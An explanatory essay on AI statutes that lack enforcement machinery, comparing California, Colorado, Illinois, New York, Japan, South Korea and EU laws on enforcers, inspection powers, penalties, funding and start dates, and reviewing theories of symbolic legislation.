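# AI Laws Without Enforcement Machinery: Why Legislatures Pass Them and What Becomes of Them

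## What it means for a law to lack enforcement machinery

Legislatures sometimes pass laws that impose duties but provide no means of enforcing them. Scholars of environmental law have written about such statutes for decades, and some new laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are similar. California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, is a clear example. Since January 2026 it has required companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or audio) to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The text, as AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces it, describes in some detail what the summary must cover, but it names no enforcer, sets no fine and gives no one the right to inspect the data. A law-firm briefing, Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, lists enforcement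 among the questions the act leaves unanswered.

Developers who ignore the act still face some legal risk. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), California's attorney general could probably sue them under the Unfair Competition Law, an older and much broader statute. That would be enforcement through general law, which means using a broad older law, such as a consumer protection law, against conduct that a newer statute covers but does not punish. Calling a law unenforceable on its own terms therefore describes only that statute. Whether another law can be used against the offender is a separate and often harder question.

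### The five parts

Enforcement machinery means the parts of a law that cause someone to act on a breach: an enforcer, power to detect breaches, penalties or remedies, money and staff, and a start date. Shen and colleagues say a disclosure law needs at least a primary agency, adequate resources for it, and penalties in proportion to the violation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme, adds monitoring and scores it separately from penalties. The start date belongs on the list because the other four have no effect until it arrives.

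An enforcer is a person or body with legal authority to bring a case. Under Colorado's 2026 AI law, that is the state attorney general. A legislature can also create a private right of action, which lets people harmed by a breach sue the offender themselves. Its absence matters most where the public enforcer has too few staff or little interest. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes a range from duties that bind only a government agency, through rights that a public enforcer protects, to rights that a person can enforce in court.

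Even specialists make mistakes about who can enforce a law. Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. Victims have no private right of action under the act, as Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) reports, but *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) says they have one.

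Power to find out means inspections, audits, compulsory reports, or anything else that brings a breach to light. US food labels show what happens without it. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture stopped random sampling. An AI model's training data is harder to check than a food's vitamin content. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so an outsider who sees only the output cannot tell what it was trained on. Illinois now requires independent audits of certain large developers, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies.

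Penalties include fines, and remedies include court orders to stop a practice or return money. Their size matters as much as their existence. Shen and colleagues put the EU AI Act's maximum fine for transparency breaches at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Some legislatures also weaken the threat with a cure period, during which an offender can fix a breach after notice and avoid a penalty. A company may then reasonably wait for notice before complying.

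Whether an agency uses its enforcement powers depends on its money and staff. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of label claims. Shen and colleagues expect a similar strain in California, where the state government has little expertise in AI.

The last element is the start date, when the enforcer can begin to act. It may fall well after the duty begins. The EU required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training data by August 2025, but did not allow fines until a year later.

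### Five ways a law can fall short

A legislature can pass a measure that imposes no duty and so binds nobody, such as a resolution that AI ought to serve the public or a bill that sets up a group to study the matter. Such bills are common. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 and found that roughly 30% focused on establishing task forces.

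AB 2013 has a different defect, a duty without a sanction. Developers must publish, and nothing in the act follows if they don't.

A law can also set a fine that nobody has the authority to impose. This can happen when a legislature writes the penalty into one act and gives responsibility for AI to a body with no power to levy it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports a similar split. Governments had created 31 bodies for AI and given 84 older ones a formal AI mandate, but the enforcement powers and the AI mandates belonged to different institutions.

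An enforcer's lack of money or information is harder to spot, because the statute looks complete. The FDA had authority over misleading labels all along, and the problem was its limited resources and its decision to stop sampling.

Finally, a legislature can write a full set of provisions and keep postponing when they take effect. Colorado's governor signed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026, and legislators later moved that date to June 2026. The delay gave the law's critics another session in which to change it. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that legislators sharply cut back the law's scope during the 2026 session.

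Some of these defects are harder to repair than others. A declaration needs a new statute, while a duty without a sanction needs an amendment or an official willing to try enforcing it through a general law. If a law has no enforcer, the legislature has to name one, and if the enforcer lacks money, the legislature has to provide it. A postponed law needs only for legislators to leave the date alone, which Colorado's did not do. One statute can also have several defects. If California added a large fine to AB 2013, the state would still have no ready way to find out whether a summary was true.

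### Symbolic laws and open declarations

Not every law without enforcement machinery is a sham. Some openly declare a goal, and the legislators who pass them don't claim that the text will compel anyone, so readers aren't misled. Others contain solemn obligations that their sponsors present as protection, although nobody could expect those obligations to work as written.

Writers disagree about which of these to call "symbolic legislation". Jens Newig, in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (2007), reserves the term for laws that purport to be effective. He excludes declaratory and aspirational laws because they impose no legal obligation in the first place and so deceive no one. Newig also thinks citizens are sometimes quite willing to be deceived. Other scholars, many of them Dutch, use the term for both kinds of law, and some use it as praise for a style of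 lawmaking in which, as *How Law Matters* (2016) describes it, compliance rests on a law's positive symbolic effects rather than on commands backed by sanctions.

Newig's narrower definition of symbolic legislation is better for judging a bill, and it applies from here on. It covers laws whose makers gain mainly from their passage and which are not equipped to achieve their stated aims. Both conditions must hold. A resolution praising trustworthy AI does not meet the second, because passing it achieves its whole aim. A poorly equipped law does not meet the first if its makers sincerely expected it to work. Missing enforcement machinery is therefore evidence that a law is symbolic, but settling the question also requires some knowledge of who wanted the law and why.

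Legislators often benefit from such a law through position-taking, that is, by being seen to support something, whatever its results. A member who votes for an AI safety bill can campaign on that vote the next morning. That benefit doesn't shrink if no one ever brings a case under the law, but it would disappear if an enforcement clause made the bill lose its majority.

### How many laws are at issue

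State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. MultiState counted 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Curl and Rozenshtein's figures for 2025, over 1,200 bills and almost 150 laws, are not an independent count because they come from MultiState.

Other trackers have quite different totals. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports 159 AI laws for 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) covers only 210 bills, those aimed at industry, and compares that figure with 1,033 in the National Conference of State Legislatures' tracker. Most of the variation probably comes from differing definitions. MultiState's total includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition, according to its tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence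 (AI) Legislation*.

The 144 laws look less imposing once MultiState sorts them by whom they bind:

| Laws enacted in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| No mandate on anyone | 27 |
| Mandates on public bodies only | 22 |
| Restrictions on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 67 |
| Mandates on private AI developers or deployers | 28 |

Deepfake laws mostly prohibit particular acts, and many make the act a crime or let the victim sue, so prosecutors or victims can enforce them. Missing machinery is a more serious worry for the last row's 28 laws in one year, which require a company to do something continuously and largely out of sight. MultiState's categories don't show how many of those 28 have a working enforcer, so finding out requires reading each statute.

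States have passed AI laws at a similar pace in 2026. Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, when several legislatures were still in session, compared with 121 laws by the same date in 2025. CCIA reported in December that nearly every state with an active session had seen AI bills. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that three states, California, New York and Illinois, have now enacted laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

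### What can become of an unenforced law

Often nothing happens at all, and that is the baseline against which to judge anything else. Three other outcomes are possible.

Someone may enforce the law later. Legislators can add a penalty, or an official can use a general law instead. Attorneys general have already been preparing to use general laws this way. According to Brookings, California's attorney general issued advice in January 2025 on applying existing state law to AI, and New Jersey's did the same with that state's discrimination law. By then, the Texas attorney general had settled with a health care company over allegedly deceptive claims about its generative AI.

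The weak law may instead crowd out a stronger one, meaning that it makes the stronger one less likely to pass. Public pressure can fade once legislators have done something, and opponents of the next bill can argue that the state has already dealt with the problem. Because these obstacles are political, a determined majority can overcome them at any time.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. A state majority cannot prevent it, and a weak federal statute could in principle displace a strict state one. In 2025 a House committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, but the Senate rejected it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Drafters who want to prevent preemption can add a savings clause, which states that a law leaves other, possibly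 stricter, laws in force.

A law without enforcement machinery may still change what companies do through norms alone. An expressive effect is a change in behaviour caused by what a law says, apart from any penalty it threatens. In one explanation, which *Law Informs Code* (2022) discusses, legislation summarises the opinion polls that legislators relied on. On that view, a company that reads a new statute learns something about what the public will not tolerate, and may adjust even if it expects no lawsuit.

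An apparent expressive effect may be only symbolic compliance, meaning policies, offices and documents that display obedience to a law without changing the conduct it targets. A developer could appoint a transparency officer, publish two paragraphs about "a variety of sources", and go on collecting data as before. People outside the company would find it hard to distinguish this from a real expressive effect.

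These outcomes can also occur together. A little voluntary compliance may persuade legislators that they needn't pass anything stronger, and a later lawsuit under general law may make it expensive to violate a norm that had been voluntary. Anyone judging a bill without enforcement machinery has to estimate how likely each outcome is and compare the result with what the legislature would otherwise have done.

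## How to check an AI statute for its enforcement machinery

Six questions are enough to check a statute. They work best in this order, which saves effort because the size of a fine doesn't matter if nobody has authority to seek it. Who owes the duty, and is it definite enough to be breached? Who may act on a breach? What can that enforcer demand to see? What can it impose? Who pays for the work? When does the law start, and can anyone cure a breach or delay the start date?

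This section uses nine AI laws as examples. California has AB 2013, on training data, and SB 53, a 2025 act on frontier developers. Illinois has a 2020 act on video job interviews and a 2026 act on frontier developers, whom New York's RAISE Act also covers. Colorado's SB 26-189, passed in 2026, covers automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The other three are Japan's AI Promotion Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act.

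### Who owes the duty, and can anyone breach it?

The quickest test is to write one sentence accusing a specific company of failing to do a specific thing by a specific date, and then check whether the wording of the act supports it.

A violation of the Illinois interview law is easy to describe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2023) requires an employer to tell applicants that AI may analyse their recorded interviews, explain how the AI works, get their consent, and delete a video within 30 days of a request. If an applicant asked for deletion on 1 March and the employer still had the video on 15 April, those facts would be enough to accuse the employer of breaking the law.

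Nobody could write an enforcement notice under Japan's act. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* states the companies' duty in a single line, which says they "shall cooperate" with measures the government implements. The same outline is open about the light approach, giving the goal of making Japan the friendliest country for developing and using AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the approach "innovation-first".

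Most AI laws fall between these two. AB 2013 lists twelve things that a developer's summary must cover, according to the current text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025). Some are yes-or-no matters, such as whether the data include personal information. Others give developers more latitude. The number of data points "may be in general ranges", and Crowell & Moring point out that the act does not define the "high-level" summary it requires. A developer that posts nothing is clearly in breach, but one that posts a few vague sentences may not be.

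One weakness of SB 53 is that it lets developers choose what they promise. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased models. The developer decides what to promise on each topic, and the state can seek a penalty if it breaks those promises. The attorney general therefore has something to enforce if a company commits to specific tests before each release, but almost nothing if it commits to "appropriate evaluation". New York's version asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics, which makes a vague framework a little harder to defend.

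Gaps are usually hidden in the definitions, because readers skip them. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and no one was killed or injured, the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of the definition. New York and Illinois legislators adopted the same wording.

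The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. To prove a breach, the state therefore has to reconstruct how a particular employer or lender reached its decisions. But the act lets the attorney general write rules that presume influence in certain situations, which would shift much of that burden.

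A single adverb or qualifier can also narrow a duty or a right. The Illinois interview law requires employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity each year only if they rely "solely" on AI analysis to choose whom to meet in person. An employer whose recruiter glances at the AI's ranking can argue that it owes no report. In Colorado, a person refused a loan or a job may ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

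Exemptions need the same care, especially those that a company can create for itself. SB 26-189 exempts systems that converse with consumers in ordinary language to give information or recommendations, provided that nobody markets or intends the system for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. A company can meet the second condition by writing a policy. The act also treats insurers subject to a separate Colorado insurance statute as compliant in their insurance business, and it exempts most health care providers and health plans from the main duties except when they make employment decisions.

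### Who may act on a breach

Look for a named official, then for the verb attached to that official, then for any words that shut other people out.

Like AB 2013, the Illinois interview law names nobody to enforce it. A hurried reader could mistake the state department that receives employers' demographic data for a regulator. The department analyses the data and tells the governor and legislature each July whether they show racial bias, but it has no power over an employer that sends nothing.

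In 2025, the legislature re-enacted the main section of AB 2013 through AB 1170, a bill for maintaining the state's codes. The new text still names no enforcer, but this is weak evidence of intent, since legislators use maintenance bills for technical corrections.

Whether a statute says "may" or "shall" matters less than lawyers' summaries tend to suggest. New York's attorney general "may" sue, while Colorado's "shall enforce" the act, but the Colorado wording probably won't make an attorney general bring a case. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that another Colorado statute, which told police they "shall" enforce restraining orders, still left them discretion. "Shall" is useful in a hearing where legislators ask an attorney general why there have been no cases.

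Words that exclude enforcers matter more. SB 53 reserves civil penalties for an action "brought only by the Attorney General", which rules out city and county prosecutors. The exclusion in Colorado's SB 26-189 is easier to miss because it follows a reference to a broader law. A breach is a deceptive trade practice and carries penalties under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which district attorneys and injured consumers can also use. But the next lines make the attorney general's authority exclusive and disapply anything in that Act that conflicts with it. Another clause rules out any new private right of action.

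SB 53 does give one group a right to sue, the frontier developer employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also award legal fees and order temporary relief. This part of the act has the most enforcement machinery, and it protects the flow of information to the state.

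A reader can also check whether that information reaches someone who can enforce the law. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue, and the office "may" pass reports to appropriate state agencies. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general. Illinois legislators avoided the problem by having developers report to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time.

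### What the enforcer can demand to see

Being able to inspect a company is very different from receiving what it chooses to write. None of the three state frontier laws gives officials a right to routinely inspect a developer's systems or records, so the state learns of a breach from published documents, incident reports and employees. State attorneys general can usually subpoena documents once they suspect a breach, but it is hard for them to reach that point without routine inspections.

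Redaction clauses widen this gap. All three laws let a developer black out trade secrets and material whose disclosure could harm public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This preserves evidence for a later subpoena, but no clause requires anyone in government to read the full version in the meantime.

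The Illinois audits are the most serious attempt to deal with this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These protections go further than anything in California or New York.

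The developer picks and pays the auditor, and nothing in the audit clause stops it from hiring a friendlier firm the next year. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, and an official who asks for access also gets it "with redactions." Yet the same act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters must have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through litigation. The audit tests only compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, so an auditor can find that a company faithfully followed a poor framework.

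Small differences in wording can decide who controls reporting. California developers send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. In New York, the office must agree to any alternative schedule. It can also consider further reporting requirements by rule, including the submission of frameworks and information after an incident. That power may matter more than the size of the fines, because officials can get missing information without going back to the legislature.

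Investigative powers vary more outside the United States. Under the EU AI Act, authorities can demand technical documentation and training data for high-risk systems, and source code when other means of checking have failed. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can require documents and inspect sites when it suspects a breach. Japan's government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance, but it can't compel an answer.

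### What the enforcer can impose

The maximum fine is the number that reaches the headlines. It needs two checks: whom it applies to, and what counts as one violation.

SB 53 shows why the first check matters. Its duties to publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk bind every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The penalty clause covers only a "*large* frontier developer", whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A smaller company that hides an incident breaches the law but faces no fine under it. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses are also limited to "large" developers. Few companies can afford training runs of that size on small revenues, but a heavily funded start-up can, and a fast-growing one gets an extra year before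 the penalties apply, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. A reader can find this gap by comparing who the duty clauses cover with who the penalty clause covers.

California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's caps them at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same caps as New York, according to both the Illinois General Assembly's Senate-passed text and Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a vendor's summary of the signed act. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

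New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. The rule resembles a licence requirement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year. It would be a strong deterrent only if a court were willing to order a company to stop operating.

Sometimes the fine is in a different law. SB 26-189 contains no figure, but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum at $20,000 per violation under the Consumer Protection Act. That act counts each affected consumer or transaction as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 1,000 rejected applicants could, on paper, face $20 million in fines.

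South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company directly for some breaches, such as not telling users that they are dealing with generative AI. For others, the ministry must order a correction and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. In the EU, the maximum fine is the same for breaches of the high-risk duties and the transparency duties, and it grows with a company's turnover.

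### Who pays for the work

The act often doesn't state its funding, so a reader also has to search the state budget. When the act does include a figure, that line is usually the most informative one in the text.

Colorado's appropriation is $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, based on the assumption that the attorney general's department needs another 0.4 of a full-time post. That is two days a week to oversee automated decisions by employers, lenders, landlords and schools across the state. Before any enforcement starts, the department must also write two sets of rules by 1 January 2027, with public comment and at least one hearing. Existing staff can help, and the law's first year may bring few complaints. Even so, legislators would probably have appropriated more if they had expected many cases.

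New York and Illinois charge each large frontier developer a proportional share of the cost of administering the state's act, so the administering office's budget doesn't depend on yearly appropriations from general revenue. These charges pay for administration, but the attorney general's lawsuits may still need other funding. The Illinois bill puts civil penalties into a fund for the attorney general's projects, which gives the attorney general some reason to bring cases.

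SB 53 provides no money for enforcement. Another section of the act, which creates a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. This kind of condition is common, and when a statute attaches it to an enforcement office, legislators can announce the office without ever opening it.

### When the law starts, and who can put it off

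A statute that doesn't state a start date may still have one. SB 53's text gives none for its main duties, yet they began on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported, because California has a default date for new statutes. A more common problem is that different parts of a statute start at different times. Illinois's 2026 act requires disclosure statements from January 2027, but frameworks and audits only from January 2028. During 2027, no one can fine a developer under the Illinois act for breaking its framework, because the act doesn't yet require it to publish one.

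In 2026, New York legislators amended the RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January 2027 instead of 90 days after becoming law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amended version as final.

Cure periods delay each case separately. Before suing under SB 26-189, Colorado's attorney general must send a notice if a cure is "deemed possible", and the company then has 60 days to fix the violation. The attorney general decides whether a cure is possible, and the act doesn't define "cure". It isn't obvious how a company could cure its failure to notify someone who lost an apartment three months ago. A company that knowingly or repeatedly breaks the law loses the right to a cure period, so waiting for the attorney general's notice before complying is risky if emails or memos show that this was the plan.

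The cure rule ends on 1 January 2030, which will make enforcement easier. The same repeal ends the attorney general's duty to report every January how many actions and cure notices there have been. Those reports start in 2028, so the legislature will get two of them.

South Korea's delay in imposing fines is easy to miss because it isn't in the statute. The AI Basic Act and its fines took effect on 22 January 2026, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose them. Officials can extend or end that period without asking the legislature.

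The EU needed new legislation to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Companies that had waited saved the money that others had already spent on complying.

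Delay can also permanently reduce the number of systems a law covers. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If the exemption's cutoff moves with the start date, each month of delay adds systems that may never have to comply.

The last pages of a statute may contain clauses that stop it from applying. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, or where federal law preempts it. All three frontier laws let developers meet state requirements by following a federal standard that officials designate as equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, a developer that follows the designated federal standard counts as complying "with this Act", which appears to cover the framework and the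 audits too. The federal standard must require equivalent audits, which limits the clause, but it would be the first thing to reread if Congress passed a frontier AI law.

### The nine statutes side by side

| Statute | Duty | Who may act | What they can see | Maximum penalty | Money | Start and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Post training-data summary; "high-level" undefined | Nobody named | What the developer posts | None | None | January 2026 |
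| California SB 53 | Publish and follow own framework; report incidents | Attorney general only; employees over retaliation | Incident reports, risk summaries, whistleblowers | $1 million per violation, large developers only | None for enforcement | January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations, some human review | Attorney general only | Records kept three years; consumer-law subpoenas | $20,000 per violation | $46,190, 0.4 of a post | January 2027; 60-day cure until 2030 |
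| Illinois AI Video Interview Act | Notice, consent, deletion in 30 days | Nobody named | Demographic data from a few employers | None | None | January 2020; data reports from 2022 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Framework, incident reports, yearly audit | Attorney general; agency for filing breaches | Redacted audit reports, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Fees from developers | Filing January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
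| New York RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports | Attorney general; new office for filing breaches | Incident reports, risk summaries, more by rule | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Charges on developers | January 2027 |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | "Cooperate" with government | Nobody | Voluntary answers | None | None for enforcement | Mostly June 2025 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Notices, labels, safety measures | Ministry of Science and ICT | Documents, on-site inspections | 30 million won | Ministry budget | January 2026; fines at least a year later |
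| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | National authorities | Documentation, data, sometimes source code | €15 million or 3% of turnover | National budgets | December 2027 and August 2028 |

Enforcement machinery fails if any part is missing, and a very weak part does almost as much damage, so the number of filled cells in a law's row is a poor measure of whether it can be enforced. South Korea's row is nearly complete, but for now the ministry isn't collecting fines. The Illinois interview law has some of the clearest duties in the table but no way to enforce them.

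### What a penalty is worth

Economists express this as an expected penalty, a way of thinking about deterrence that Gary Becker made standard in the 1960s:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a penalty once detected × size of the penalty

If a state has a 10% chance of detecting a breach and then a 50% chance of winning a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has good estimates of the real ones for AI laws, so it helps to try several.

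The formula can also run backwards, from what a company gains to the penalty that would deter it:

penalty needed = gain from the breach ÷ overall chance of a penalty

If skipping a promised safety test let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $20 million, again an illustrative figure, the fine would have to reach $400 million for the expected penalty to match the gain, given the same 5% overall chance of a penalty. Even a state that caught and fined every offender would need a fine of $20 million, and SB 53 caps fines at $1 million.

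The cap applies to each violation, though. If one successful case covered many breaches, the fines would reach $400 million with 400 breaches at California's cap, or 134 on New York's rising scale. Colorado's fine is small, but it would reach the same total if 20,000 consumers didn't get notices, and a large employer or bank might have that many. An EU fine of 3% would reach it for a company with worldwide turnover of about $13 billion.

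Better detection helps too. If audits raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, and the chance of a penalty after detection stayed at 50%, the fine needed would drop from $400 million to $80 million. A cure period, by contrast, cuts the expected penalty to nearly zero for a first, unknowing breach that the company fixes in time, whatever the cap, because detection would then rarely lead to a penalty.

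The formula leaves out several consequences that make a breach worse for a company. A public finding that a developer lied about catastrophic risk could drive away its customers, investors or staff. A court injunction that delayed a release by three months might hurt it far more than any fine in the table. Repeated violations raise the caps in New York and Illinois, end the cure period in Colorado, and lead officials to watch more closely. The formula also leaves out a factor that reduces the penalty, since companies often settle for less than the maximum and pay years later.

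The gain also varies from breach to breach, so the same fine can deter one breach and not another. If the expected penalty is $50,000, a developer that would save $30,000 of staff time by not posting a transparency report has a reason to post it. The same penalty gives that developer no reason to delay a release if releasing early is worth $20 million.

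## Explaining why a legislature left the machinery out

The reason a legislature left enforcement out of a statute affects what is likely to happen next. If legislators omitted a fine because nobody knew what to require, they may add one after a review. If the companies that would have paid the fine persuaded them to drop it, those companies will probably oppose any attempt to restore it.

Political scientists and sociologists have several explanations. Some involve a cynical bargain, while others describe legislators who acted in good faith. Each implies something different about a bill's wording and the record of how it passed.

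### Norway's Housemaid Act

In December 1948 Norway adopted a temporary act on the working conditions of domestic servants. It generally limited the working day to ten hours and required overtime pay, regular Sundays off and a fixed weekday off. About a year after the act took effect, Vilhelm Aubert, Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri interviewed 218 housewives and 221 maids in Oslo. Around half of the maids worked more than ten hours a day, and a fifth had no regular Sunday off. According to *Lovers virkning* ("The Effect of Laws"), a Norwegian thesis chapter that reviews the study, 18% of those interviewed had never heard of the act, and a third of the maids couldn't name any of its provisions. The researchers found practically no link between knowing the act and obeying it.

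The act was new at the time, which might have explained the results. But Eckhoff led a similar survey in three other cities six years later, and the findings were much the same, except that people who knew the rules followed them somewhat more often than in the first survey.

The study started a debate about what the legislators had wanted. The researchers interpreted the act as a political compromise in which supporters got a law that appeared to protect maids and opponents got one without effective rules for enforcing it.

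This bargain works because each side gets the part of the statute it values more, so both can vote for the whole. Newspapers report the duties, and supporters can show them to voters. Few people read the enforcement clauses, but those clauses largely determine what the law will cost an employer.

Aubert's later article *Some Social Functions of Legislation* (1967) describes a contradiction in the parliamentary debate. Members presented the act both as little more than a record of existing custom, which made strong enforcement seem unnecessary, and as an important social reform. The same contradiction is worth looking for today, such as when a sponsor calls a bill historic in a press release but tells a committee that responsible companies already comply.

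The legal sociologist Max Rheinstein saw a similar bargain in divorce law. The journal issue introduction *from the editor* summarises his view that the gap between law and practice is an implicit compromise between people who cannot make public concessions on such a charged subject. If so, this explanation should fit best where giving way in public would be embarrassing, and is much less convincing for a technical bill that few voters have heard of.

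### Reassurance, credit and blame

Aubert's compromise requires both sides to know what they are trading, but the American political scientist Murray Edelman described a process in which one side doesn't. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (Edelman, 1960) distinguishes an interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols that suggest someone has dealt with a threat. A large, unorganised public with poor information responds mainly to symbols, while a small, organised group with precise information pursues resources. After a law passes, the public feels reassured and stops watching, but the regulated companies keep negotiating with officials about what the law will mean in practice.

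Edelman's most distinctive claim is that companies can end up better off than with no law at all. Econlib's *a must read* (2010), a blog post, quotes a passage on how legal reassurance lets organised groups claim more resources than they otherwise could. Edelman's example was the Federal Communications Commission, which emphasised public service most when it allowed more concentrated ownership or let owners transfer licences at inflated prices.

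The post then predicted that banks would extract money more efficiently with Elizabeth Warren in place. At the time, Warren was helping to set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The prediction now looks wrong, since the bureau obtained more than $10 billion for consumers in its first decade. But the bureau had investigators, the power to fine and its own source of funding, so its record is a poor test of Edelman's claim about laws that have none of these.

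A more serious problem for the theory is that the public may not stay quiet. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in 1967 that many Black Americans had turned from hope to bitterness as they saw civil rights laws pass while segregated schools and slums remained. Those laws didn't reassure the people they were supposed to protect, who could see every day that little had changed. Reassurance probably lasts longer when people can't see the results. A photographer, for example, usually has no way to learn whether an AI developer trained a model on her pictures.

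Barry and Blühdorn, in *Symbolic environmental politics*, object to dividing society into deceivers and deceived. Many citizens want to protect the environment but also to keep habits they know damage it. Symbolic measures let them express their wish to protect it without giving up those habits, which is close to Newig's point that people are sometimes willing to be deceived. One way to distinguish this account from Edelman's is to see how people react when a journalist reveals that a popular law has no enforcer. They should be angry if Edelman is right, but will probably lose interest quickly if Barry and Blühdorn are right.

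Mayhew (2004), in *Congress*, the second edition of a 1974 book, assumes that members of Congress mainly want re-election. A member can claim credit for a new bridge in the district, because voters may believe that the member personally got it built. Claiming personal credit for cleaner air is much harder, because it depends on hundreds of votes and thousands of officials. On such questions, members therefore get credit for position-taking, not for passing or implementing laws, according to *Mayhew*, adambrown.info's study notes on the book.

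An enforcement clause may only provoke the people who would have to pay, so the safest bill for a legislator imposes strict duties with no consequences for breaking them. The duties can even be too strict to apply, as John Dwyer argued about the Clean Air Act's section on toxic pollutants. *How Law Matters* suggests why voters accept such laws. Someone who supports a ban on euthanasia to express their moral views won't easily change their mind on learning that the ban leads to more hidden cases.

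The trouble with Mayhew's theory is that almost any vote fits it. Voting for heavy fines is also a way of taking a position, and plenty of voters like heavy fines. Sponsors' later actions are better evidence of their motives. A sponsor who wanted only the credit will issue a statement when the governor signs the bill and then forget about it, while one who wanted results will ask for a budget, hold a hearing and complain when the rules are late.

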